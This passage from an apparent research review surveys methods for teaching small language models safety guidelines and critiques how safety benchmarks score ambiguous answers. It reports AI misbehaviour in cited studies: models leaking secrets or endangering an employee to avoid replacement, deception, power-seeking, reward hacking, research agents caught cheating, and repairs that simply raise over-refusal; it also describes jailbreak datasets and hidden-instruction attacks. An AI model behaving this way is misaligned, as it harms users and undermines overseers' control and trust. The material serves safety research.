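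The same teacher also helped larger students. Llama models divide text into different tokens from SafeLM, so the method has to match up stretches of text before it can compare probabilities. After the mathematics training, the ASR of Llama-3-8B was 11.9% with the teacher and 16.7% without it, and that of Llama-3.2-3B was 11.6% with the teacher and 18.7% without it. A cruder method that compared tokens by position left Llama-3.2-3B with an ASR of 23.6%, higher than without the teacher. The benefit was smaller than for SmolLM2, perhaps because much of the teacher's signal is lost when the two models' tokens differ. SafeLM was the only safety-pretrained teacher in the study, and its training did not involve a written guideline that a developer could replace.

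### Where the findings conflict

These studies recommend three different teachers: a reasoning model of 14 billion parameters, the student itself, and a model of 1.7 billion parameters with very little general knowledge. Differences in training method explain most of the apparent conflict. In EASE, the teacher has to write reasoning that a small student can reproduce, so a model that reasons badly is useless. The student does not copy text from SafeLM, which only has to assign low probabilities to harmful continuations, a task that requires far less general knowledge. In *More is Less*, the stronger model's answers failed as one half of a DPO pair, which is little evidence of how SFT on the same answers would perform.

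EASE and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* both transfer safety reasoning from larger models to smaller ones, so their findings on teacher size do conflict. EASE's result covers only one student and 250 requests, which is too little to show that medium-sized teachers are generally best.

It is also unclear whether a student should learn a written guideline from its own answers or a teacher's. None of these studies compared the two by training the same student on each in separate runs, with the same requests, guideline and filter, under both SFT and DPO. If training on its own answers made the student safer only under DPO, the shortcut through style would be the likely reason. If it made the student safer under both methods, the distance between the teacher's answers and the student's would be a better explanation.

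## Tests of whether the behaviour extends to new cases and lasts

Developers write guidelines partly to cover requests that the training examples don't. Most of the experiments described so far tested students on the same general kind of request they were trained on. Even PolicyAlign's tests in medicine, law and finance used a separately trained model for each profession. A harder test is to put the model in a different kind of situation, or to train it on something unrelated and then check its behaviour again.

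### Identical examples, different values

A set of training examples usually fits more than one lesson. A student model that declines to help with secret tracking may have learned to protect people's privacy, or only to refuse when someone asks about a partner's location. These lessons lead to different answers when an employer asks how to read an employee's private messages. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to steer the model towards the intended lesson by training it on text about its guideline before training it on any examples.

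Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The raw model trains on a varied set of synthetic documents that discuss the guideline and the reasons behind it, predicting each token as it would in any other text. It then goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on ordinary conversations that follow the guideline.

Li and colleagues first tried this on two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, using preferences about cheese. They trained one copy on documents that attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. They then trained both on the same SFT conversations, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first model tended to prefer cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.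 The result held on average over four training runs. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly, so both stages contributed.

The experiment shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can use a written explanation to interpret its training examples. But the documents described the general value outright, so some of the effect probably came directly from them. A preference for cheap goods is also much easier to act on than a safety rule that conflicts with what the user wants.

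Li and colleagues tested safety on two models with 32 billion parameters, which are much larger than small models. In the test, the model handles a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and can try to prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. The SFT data contained only short conversations without tools. Midtraining followed by SFT reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% on Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% on Qwen3-32B. SFT on answers with reasoning, a simpler method modelled on deliberative alignment, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. On Qwen3-32B, however, the simpler method caught up as the number of examples approached 80,000, so the midtraining documents help most when examples are scarce.

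The wording of the guideline also mattered. Li and colleagues compared a list of five rules with two longer versions, one explaining the reasons for each rule and the other splitting the rules into many sub-rules. Both longer versions reduced harmful actions. Models given only the five rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the five rules alone, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations. A developer who cuts a guideline into short testable rules, as SpecAlign does, may therefore be discarding text that helps the model apply them.

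### How far reading about good behaviour carries over

Documents can also influence a small model without stating a guideline. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. For one model, about 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic stories, articles and papers in which an AI system could gain something by deceiving people or seizing power but chose not to. The test presented similar situations with two possible actions. The ordinary model chose the harmful action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents did so 9% of the time. On questions for which Tice and colleagues had generated no documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. After both models received the same SFT and DPO, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, these rates were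 34% and 9%.

These differences are large, but Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the questions in the same two-choice format. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test on more varied tasks. The researchers trained copies of a model similar in size to the company's proprietary o4-mini on part of the same collection of documents, then trained them to reason, without any safety training. On the two-choice questions, they found the same pattern with smaller gaps. In realistic chats, the copy trained on documents about well-behaved AI behaved about as well as the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AI. On tasks where the model acts through tools, neither copy differed on average from a model that was not trained on the documents.

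On some chat tests, both copies did better than the model without documents. Tice and colleagues similarly found that, after SFT and DPO, their model with added stories of harmful AI chose the harmful action less often than the ordinary model. Reading about the subject may help a model recognise such situations, however the AI in the story behaves. These results don't contradict Li and colleagues, whose documents explained a particular guideline and whose later examples followed it. But they show that a gain on questions close to the training text is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

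The same problem affects training on example answers. For *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4, a large proprietary model, on thousands of scenarios resembling a test of blackmail and sabotage. When they selected answers in which the model behaved well, the rate of harmful actions fell from 22% to 15%. When they generated the answers under guidelines, which they added to the system prompt and removed before training, the rate fell to about 3%. Yet training on scenarios so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

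A different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, worked better, even though the model never has to resist temptation itself. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations did as well on the original test as training on 85 million tokens of the close imitations, and produced the best result on a broader audit. In the last step of making the data, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of its constitution in context. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI, which lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Their results support the method of Li and colleagues, but they come from models far more capable than small ones.

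### An automated search for repairs in small models

Chat requests, tools and ethical dilemmas cover only a few of the ways a model can go wrong. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to develop fixes for ten alignment failures in models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed methods and wrote the training code. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics card. A separate program scored the result, and the agents saw one another's scores before trying again. They continued for up to 48 hours.

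To prevent methods from copying Claude's own alignment, a monitor rejected any that trained on answers from Claude or from any model larger than the one being repaired. The experiment is therefore about repair through data and training in general, and does not test whether a small model can learn a guideline from a stronger teacher. Most of the methods (74%) used text that the small model had written itself.

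Anthropic reports the results as the percentage of the "safety gap closed". For one benchmark $b$, the share is

$$\mathrm{closed}_b=\frac{s_b-s_b^{0}}{1-s_b^{0}}$$

where $s_b^{0}$ is the model's score before training, $s_b$ its score afterwards, and 1 a perfect score. A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap. Each failure has three to five sets of scores, which Chen and colleagues combine with a geometric mean. Shares of 90%, 90% and 10% give 43%, whereas their ordinary average is 63%. If even one score fails to improve, the result is zero. The table shows the best method for each failure, along with the test that the agents never saw.

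| Failure | Model | Gap closed | Withheld test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a user's false belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | False premises, with repeated pressure |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | Science questions |
| Making claims a source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Seeking power | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | New text-based games |
| Violating privacy | Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) | 57% | Questions on European data protection law |
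| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | Scenes with two people |
| Complying with jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) | 67% | StrongREJECT |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | An agent using tools |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | A new set of incentives to deceive |
| Exploiting a flawed measure of success | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | Choices between reward and ethics in games |

Over several runs on deception, Claude closed an average of 85% of the gap, while proposals by six experienced human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours Claude because the humans had up to eight hours to write a proposal but could not test and improve it, and because Claude's result for each run is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. According to Anthropic, Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

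The withheld tests are stronger evidence. On all ten, the method that scored highest during the search beat the untrained model. Some of these tests were close to the ones the agents had used, such as new games from the same collection. The test for hidden instructions differed more, moving from plain text to an agent with tools. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In audits where Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new scenarios and talked to the models for up to five turns, the repaired models did better on almost every failure.

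However, a higher benchmark score did not always mean better behaviour in these audits. On deception, where 10 is the worst possible audit score, the untrained model scored 7.5. The top-ranked method lowered this to 5.7, but a method from the middle of the ranking lowered it further, to 5.4. One method with a barely positive benchmark score raised it to 8.1.

Chen and colleagues also tested agents that could see only one benchmark. On hidden instructions, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. On jailbreaks, they gave each of three teams a different benchmark. All three teams improved their score on their own benchmark, but almost none of the improvement carried over to the others. Many methods had simply made the model refuse more. With HarmBench as the target, methods that failed a check for over-refusal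 closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. Tuning guideline-conditioned data against a single set of harmful requests could likewise produce gains that don't carry over to other requests, or a model that refuses too much.

The training method seems to matter more than the freedom to design new data. SFT alone closed at most 6.0% of the gap in the tendency to agree with users, whatever data the agents used. Adding a KL term, which makes the model learn from its own predictions, raised this to 18.7%, and lifting all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, on one model, but the result agrees with comparisons of SFT and self-distillation on safety requests.

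Scores for following instructions fell on all ten repaired models, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, although Anthropic's summary states that the repairs did not degrade the models' capabilities. These methods still passed the capability check because, with only 200 test prompts, it could not reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. The check covered only instructions, mathematics and general knowledge, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other abilities may have suffered. They also acknowledge that rare or newly discovered failures have no benchmark to train against, and that they did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, though none of those attempts supplied a reported result.

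### Safety after further fine-tuning

People who download a small model often train it further, and even harmless data can weaken its safety, as school mathematics did in the experiment by Shang and colleagues. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, tried to prevent this by mixing safety examples into the new training data. Developers rarely publish the safety data they used, so the model writes a substitute by generating requests on safety topics and answering them. A separate classifier then finds the unsafe answers, and a revision step replaces them with safe ones.

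If safety examples make up a share $r$ of the data, the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\big[\log P_{\theta}(y\mid x)\big]-\frac{r}{1-r}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{safety}}\big[\log P_{\theta}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $P_{\theta}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to request $x$, and each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over one kind of example. Fang and colleagues set $r$ to 0.1, so the safety term has one-ninth of the weight of the new task. They fine-tuned four models on each of five tasks, including mathematics and medical questions. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers afterwards, with Aegis and BeaverTails as publicly available alternatives to the model's own safety data.

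| Model | No safety data | BeaverTails | Aegis | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.95 | 14.01 | 2.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 6.28 | 31.60 | 3.62 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16.41 | 42.21 | 11.78 | 10.70 |
| Mistral v0.3, 7 billion | 45.54 | 43.42 | 12.81 | 13.68 |

GR-SAP helped every model, whereas BeaverTails made three of the four much less safe. OLMo 2 is the only one whose original safety data are public, and mixing in those data gave 0.60%, about the same as GR-SAP. GR-SAP can therefore work as well as the original data it replaces, at least on a model that was already very safe.

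GR-SAP made Llama 3 safer than it was before fine-tuning. The original model gave harmful answers to 10.5% of WildJailbreak requests. Mathematics training alone raised this to about 23%, but with GR-SAP it fell below 1%. Most of the improvement came from the revised answers. When Fang and colleagues removed unsafe answers instead of revising them, Llama's average rate of harmful answers was 4.99%, not much better than the 5.91% with no filtering or revision. Requests that the model currently gets wrong are evidently the most useful to train on, which fits PolicyAlign's choice of requests where the guideline changes the answer.

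Raising the share of safety data from 10% to 30% did not help further. With the larger share, Llama's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak after mathematics training rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. The safety data usually had little effect on performance at the new task, but Mistral's accuracy on a pronoun-resolution test fell from 82.4% to 73.1%. Fang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so part of the safety gain could come from models refusing more requests of all kinds. The method works only if whoever fine-tunes the model cooperates, so it can prevent accidental damage but not a deliberate attack.

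To test whether safety lasts without such help, Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The rates of harmful choices hardly changed, whether or not the models had been trained on the added early documents. The extra training was too mild to damage any of the models, so the test cannot show that early documents make safe behaviour more durable. In a harsher test, the early documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model behave badly in general.

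Evidence from larger models is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from documents and better examples lasted through reinforcement learning, but the comparison model also became safer during that stage, so the reinforcement learning was hardly a threat to safety. At OpenAI, reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming largely removed the harm done by training on stories of badly behaved AI. Later training can evidently remove the influence of such documents, whether good or bad.

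None of these experiments trained a small model with SFT or DPO on guideline-conditioned data, fine-tuned it on an unrelated task, and then tested whether it still followed the guideline. GR-SAP has the closest design. A developer could adapt it by generating the replayed answers with the guideline in context and comparing the resulting model with one that received no replay.

### What else the training data carry

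All the filters described so far check individual examples for visible faults. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, tested whether removing such faults makes training data safe. Dixit trained Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, on sets of about 1,000 trajectories, which are records of the steps a model takes to complete a task using tools. Dixit then measured how often the trained models leaked confidential information in an unrelated scenario.

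| Training data | Leaking |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Public collection of tool use | 7.3% |
| Harmless trajectories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless trajectories by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Trajectories with some harmful steps | 24.9% |
| The same trajectories without the harmful steps | 24.6% |

Removing the harmful steps, such as slowing down another user's program, made no difference. Gemini had written these trajectories under instructions to include harm, and the instructions apparently affected the rest of the text too. Even trajectories that were harmless from the start increased leaking, and the size of the increase depended on whether Claude or Gemini had written them, although both had received the same instructions and tasks. Dixit could not determine whether the cause was the choice of tools and wording or the order of the steps.

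The difference between Claude's and Gemini's data is much less certain than the overall increase. The 95% intervals, 9.0% to 13.1% and 13.2% to 17.8%, nearly overlap, and they do not account for variation between fine-tuning runs. The result also depends on one version of one scenario. In a similar test of blackmail, neither harmless set raised the rate. The trajectories contained no reasoning, unlike much of the data used to teach guidelines, and nobody has repeated the experiment on a small model.

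Still, some findings suggest that hidden effects may occur in smaller models. Schaffelder and Gatt found that answers to ordinary questions changed the safety of an 8-billion-parameter model by different amounts depending on who had written them. Dixit also cites earlier work in which a teacher model passed on a trait set by its prompt to students from other model families, even after the whole dataset was paraphrased. Guideline-conditioned data rely on this kind of transfer, which may also pass on traits that the guideline doesn't mention.

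A developer can look for such effects by training copies of the student on harmless answers from each candidate teacher and testing them on tasks far from the training data. Standard safety benchmarks may not be enough. In Dixit's experiment, scores on tests of truthfulness, toxic language and gender bias worsened by similar amounts for all the trained models, even though some leaked secrets three times as often as others.

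## Audits of safety benchmarks on small models

The results so far rest on about half a dozen public sets of requests, most of which researchers designed and tested on larger models. Small models often give answers that neither help the user nor refuse, which these tests were not built to handle. How such answers are scored can determine which of two models looks safer.

### What the benchmarks ask and how they score answers

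*SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) is the simplest of them. It has 100 short English requests that almost any model should refuse, such as "Tell me how to make a bomb", with 20 each on self-harm, physical harm, illegal items, fraud and child abuse. Three trained annotators labelled every answer as unsafe or not. They did not count garbled answers as unsafe, or some answers that complied but were useless. For example, one model with 3 billion parameters said that you make a bomb by mixing a few chemicals together, which is too vague to help anyone. Vidgen and colleagues point out that a perfect score means only that the test found no risk.

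*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is broader, with 510 harmful tasks, 400 of them text-only. Half of the text tasks are plain requests. The rest ask for copyrighted text or come with supporting material. For example, one gives a voter's profile and asks for an email persuading her that an election was rigged. A classifier decides whether the model complied. A clear attempt counts as a successful attack even if, say, the spyware the model writes does not run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to measure a model's safety separately from its ability.

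Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, made the opposite choice. They wanted to know how much an answer would help an attacker, so their 313 questions have answers that a person could check, and a judge rates each reply by

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply that complies, with ratings of 0.75 for specific and 0.5 for convincing, scores 0.625. Gibberish scores 0, exactly like a refusal.

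WildJailbreak supplies the disguised requests in many of the experiments above. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), the paper that introduced it, searched logs of real conversations for the tricks people use on chatbots and found about 5,700 distinct kinds. Language models then combined these tricks to disguise plain harmful requests. The dataset's 262,000 requests and answers fall into four groups: plain harmful, disguised harmful, plain harmless and disguised harmless.

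Researchers often use AIR-Bench for its breadth. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains 5,694 requests covering 314 categories of risk drawn from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. Some requests involve tasks that other benchmarks ignore, such as deciding from a customer's finances whether to grant a loan. GPT-4o scores each response 0 for harmful help, 0.5 for an unclear answer and 1 for a refusal. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticises AIR-Bench for testing a model in isolation, one message at a time, and for not explaining how a score translates into risk once people use the model.

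XSTest measures over-refusal with harmless questions that look dangerous. It also makes allowances for weak models, because Röttger and colleagues count any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, even if it is inaccurate or irrelevant.

A study may use a benchmark's requests but score the answers differently. Wu and colleagues, for instance, took their requests from StrongREJECT but reported an attack success rate (ASR) instead of the benchmark's graded score. An incoherent answer normally counts as safe under ASR.

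### How incoherent answers earn half marks

Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, examined what happens when such answers are common. They ran 26 models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters, from GPT-2 (2019) to recent Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and collected 715,312 judged answers. More than three-quarters came from SALAD-Bench, a set of 21,318 requests, and were judged by the benchmark's own classifier. GPT-4o judged the other 161,044, from AIR-Bench, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests. A fifth benchmark, BBQ, tests social bias with multiple-choice questions and needs no judge.

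The three benchmarks that GPT-4o judged were scored with HELM Safety, a Stanford evaluation package that gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 and averages the results. HELM uses this scale in place of HarmBench's yes-or-no classifier. If a model answers a request for a weapon with a string of unrelated sentences, the reply can't be classed as harmful or as a refusal, so it gets 0.5. A model that wrote only gibberish would therefore average 0.5, while a model that refused 40% of harmful requests and complied with the rest would average 0.4.

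On AIR-Bench, the smallest GPT-2, which learned only to predict text, averaged 0.59, and Llama-3.2-3B, which has had safety training, averaged 0.53. GPT-2 refused 24% of the requests and gave unclear answers to 69%, while Llama refused 50%. Zeng and colleagues rank models by the share of refusals alone, which avoids this result.

On a subset of 16 models, the ambiguity rate was 55% on HarmBench and 6% on SimpleSafetyTests. When Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters replaced GPT-4o as judge, the rates were 47% and 3%. SALAD-Bench also produced many ambiguous answers, but its classifier gives only a probability that an answer is unsafe. Shaik and colleagues created the ambiguous category themselves by setting two thresholds for each model, so those results are weaker evidence about the benchmark.

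These averages overstate the problem for several models that developers often train. The table shows HarmBench results for six of the 26 models. The mean gives ambiguous answers half marks, and the last column is an adjusted score that Shaik and colleagues propose.

| Model | Harmful | Ambiguous | Safe | Mean | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 1% | 26% | 73% | 0.86 | 0.64 |
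| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 13% | 10% | 77% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 22% | 18% | 59% | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| OPT, 125 million | 1% | 82% | 17% | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 3% | 92% | 5% | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Danube2, 1.8 billion | 51% | 34% | 14% | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The Gemma, Qwen and Llama models in the table gave ambiguous answers to 10% to 26% of the requests, except for two smaller Gemma models, which reached 40% and 61%. The oldest models, GPT-2 and OPT, mostly exceeded 80%, as did some recent ones, such as OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters. The DeepSeek model, which STAR-1 used as a student, had the highest rate, 92%, but this probably reflects the token limit more than the model's safety. Shaik and colleagues stopped every answer at 512 tokens, so a model that reasons at length may not have reached its answer. On BBQ, where they allowed a single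 token, the DeepSeek model often wrote "Okay" instead of choosing a letter and scored close to zero.

### Counting the same answers differently

Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 30% of requests, ambiguous answers to 10% and safe answers to 60%, while model B's figures are 5%, 70% and 25%. Which model ranks as safer depends on how the benchmark scores ambiguous answers.

| Treatment of ambiguous answers | Model A | Model B |
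|---|---|---|
| Half marks | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Counted as harmful | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Counted as safe | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Dropped | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Model A scores higher than model B if ambiguous answers get half marks, but lower if the evaluator drops them. The two models tie when an ambiguous answer is worth about 0.58, so A's small lead at the usual value of 0.5 comes from the scoring rule, not from either model's behaviour.

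Dropping the answers also has a drawback, because B's 0.83 then describes only 30% of its answers. These are probably not typical, since they include its responses to the requests it interpreted well enough to answer clearly.

Shaik and colleagues recalculated their rankings with ambiguous answers worth 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1, and again with those answers excluded. On HarmBench, a model's best and worst ranks differed by an average of 7.4 places out of 16 with GPT-4o as judge and 4.5 with Llama as judge. On SimpleSafetyTests, they differed by about one place on average. Based on the published shares of each type of answer for all 26 models, Llama-3.2-3B would rank fifth or sixth on HarmBench if ambiguous answers counted as harmful, but 19th or 20th, well behind the 125-million-parameter OPT, if they counted as safe.

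If one model gives both fewer harmful answers and more safe answers than another, it ranks higher however the evaluator scores ambiguous answers, and also if the evaluator drops them. Gemma 2 ranks above Danube2 on this basis, with 1% harmful and 73% safe answers against Danube2's 51% and 14%. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters also ranks above Llama-3.2-3B. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 can't be ranked against each other this way, because Gemma 2 gave fewer harmful answers and Qwen2.5 gave more safe ones.

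The strongest argument for the existing benchmarks is that they separate models that plainly comply from models that plainly refuse, which is often all a developer needs to know. In the original SimpleSafetyTests experiment, without a system prompt, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters gave no unsafe answers, while 49% of answers from Mistral with 7 billion and 69% from Dolly v2 with 12 billion were unsafe. Changing how a few garbled replies are scored would not close such gaps. The GPT-4o and Llama judges' labels also rarely conflicted outright on HarmBench, where only 4% of answers were labelled harmful by one judge and safe by the other. For another 21% of answers, only one judge labelled the answer ambiguous.

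The two judges can disagree even when the ambiguity rate is low. On SimpleSafetyTests, they gave opposite verdicts on 11% of answers. This figure does not show whether either judge matches human opinion.

### Is the adjusted score fair to model B?

To keep unclear answers from inflating a result, Shaik and colleagues propose reporting an adjusted score beside the mean:

$$S_{\mathrm{adj}}=S_{\mathrm{raw}}\,(1-\mathrm{AR})$$

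Here $S_{\mathrm{raw}}$ is the mean with half marks and AR is the ambiguity rate. Model A scores 0.65 × 0.9 = 0.585, and model B scores 0.60 × 0.3 = 0.18. Model B now scores far lower than model A, although it gives a sixth as many harmful answers.

The formula penalises ambiguity twice, by giving an ambiguous answer only half a mark and then by shrinking the total. A simple check reveals how severe this is. If all of B's ambiguous answers became harmful, B would be harmful 75% of the time and never ambiguous, and its adjusted score would rise from 0.18 to 0.25. The general rule follows from a little algebra. With $s$ as the share of safe answers,

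$$S_{\mathrm{adj}}-s=\mathrm{AR}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-S_{\mathrm{raw}}\right)$$

and $s$ is also the score the model would have if every ambiguous answer were harmful. So for any model with a mean above 0.5, turning ambiguous answers into harmful ones improves the adjusted score. Gemma 2 would go from 0.64 to 0.73 by giving dangerous help in a quarter of cases.

The real rankings are unfair in the same way. Danube2 has a higher adjusted score than OPT, even though it gave harmful answers to 51% of HarmBench requests and OPT to 1%. The adjustment also moves Qwen2.5 above Gemma 2, although Qwen2.5's harmful rate is 13% and Gemma 2's is 1%.

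Shaik and colleagues intend the formula to show how much of a mean rests on clear verdicts, not to serve as a calibrated measure of safety. A low value does indicate that a benchmark provides little information about a model, but the formula should not be used to rank models by safety. Their simpler recommendation, to report the ambiguity rate as a result in its own right, is better. With the harmful, ambiguous and safe shares side by side, readers can handle them in whatever way suits their purpose. Someone choosing a model for immediate use may care mostly about the harmful share, while a researcher who wants to know whether a model has learned to refuse also needs the safe share.

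### What predicts an ambiguous answer

Shaik and colleagues found that, across requests, the ambiguity rate rose with the answers' length, proportion of content words, and perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and is high for garbled writing. The ambiguity rate was lower when neighbouring sentences in an answer were related in meaning and when the answer stayed close to the topic of the request.

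They then trained classifiers to predict from such features whether the judge would call an answer ambiguous. Their measure gives equal weight to ambiguous and clear answers, so guessing would score 50%. The classifiers scored 77% on AIR-Bench, 79% on HarmBench and 62% on SALAD-Bench. On six models excluded from training, they scored 80% on AIR-Bench and 83% on HarmBench, so ambiguity is fairly systematic across models. Classifiers trained on either AIR-Bench or HarmBench also worked on the other (71% and 75%), but transfer to or from SALAD-Bench was weaker (55% to 60%).

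The evidence about the models themselves is weaker. Models trained to follow instructions had lower ambiguity rates (a correlation of −0.49). The correlation with parameter count was only −0.27, which could easily be chance with 26 models. Even the result for instruction training is uncertain, because Shaik and colleagues tested 13 features and many of the models belong to the same families.

Their conclusion that the automated tests are biased by surface features linked to ability goes a little too far. As they acknowledge elsewhere, a judge is right to call gibberish ambiguous, so even a good judge would show a link between garbled text and ambiguity. No human reviewed the ambiguous answers, so nobody knows how many were garbled, how many were evasive, and how many contained partial help that a judge should have caught. The main fault is giving these different answers the same half mark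 and then averaging the scores.

### When ability looks like safety, and when it looks like danger

The four GPT-2 models are an unusually clear example of how ability affects a safety score. They all had the same kind of training and no safety training, so they differ mainly in size. On AIR-Bench, the share of harmful answers was 7% for the smallest model, then 14%, 23% and 25% as size increased. The smallest model gave fewer harmful answers because it was less able to write what the user asked for, not because it was more cautious.

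HarmBench's rule of counting attempts should reduce this effect, and Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and resistance to attack within six model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The exception was copyright requests, where the test requires the actual protected text. The largest models did worse on these, probably because smaller ones could not reproduce the text.

If a small model's ASR falls after safety training, the model may have learned to refuse, or the training may have damaged it so badly that it can no longer answer anything usefully. SafeLM, the teacher in the experiment by Shang and colleagues, had a very low ASR but also very little general knowledge. Its student is more convincing evidence of learned refusal, because it matched that ASR without losing general ability.

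Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that damage to a model can also make it look more dangerous. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on harmless tasks and then gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. One task, ARC, consists of school science questions that the model answers with a single letter. Some models trained on it began to answer everything that way, including requests for dangerous information. Llama Guard judged many of these single-letter answers unsafe, although they would be of almost no use to someone trying to cause harm. The measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49% for Qwen3-4B and from 7% to 36% for Qwen3-8B.

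Incoherence therefore lowers the ASR with one judge and raises it with another, while a third gives incoherent answers half marks. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting the perplexity of the answers alongside any safety score, so that readers can tell when the model has become incoherent. That would expose the single-letter answers, but it could miss a model that repeats one fluent sentence, like the Llama model in Zhang's experiment that kept wishing the user a great day, because repetition is easy to predict.

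They also argue that researchers should choose their training settings by performance on a real task, as a developer would, and report that performance. One of their comparisons used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters trained on science questions. SafeLoRA, a method that corrects weight changes to protect a model's safety, reduced the model's harmful answers from 10.8% to 6.0%, but accuracy on the science questions fell from 55.4% to 46.3%. A developer who needs the model for science may not want that tradeoff, and could not have seen it from the safety figure alone.

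The choice of benchmark also affected the results. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, but more on a selection from BeaverTails. Researchers who used only one of these sets could have concluded that the training made the model safer or less safe, depending on which set they chose.

### How much scores vary between runs

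Repeating an experiment can change the result, even with the same benchmark and judge. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two collections of ordinary instructions. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, Llama complied with 73% of SORRY-Bench's unsafe requests after one run and 82% after another.

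Sampling adds more variation because many models choose each token partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. When Fraser and colleagues gave the same model the same requests five times at a temperature of 0.7, the scores differed, especially for the fine-tuned models. One Llama model scolded the user in one response to a request for an insult aimed at Asian students, and produced a xenophobic tirade in another. On average, the Llama models complied more often at 0.7 than at 0, where a model always picks the most likely token. But the results for individual seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with a single trained model might have found the reverse. Temperature made no visible difference for Mistral.

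Details that papers often leave out can matter as much. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum answer length could change the ASR by up to 30% when evaluators detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. They fixed the length at 512 tokens for HarmBench to make results comparable, but the DeepSeek model's results suggest that this limit may not suit models that reason before answering.

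A spread of nine points is far larger than many differences between training methods. PolicyAlign's average ASR, for example, was about one point lower than SFT's. The comparison is imperfect because a model that complies with 3% of requests has much less room to vary than one that complies with 78%. Still, establishing a one-point difference would take several training runs per method. PolicyAlign's larger reduction on Qwen2.5-7B, from 31.5% to 7%, is well beyond anything Fraser and colleagues observed from changing the seed alone.

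### Training and test requests from one dataset

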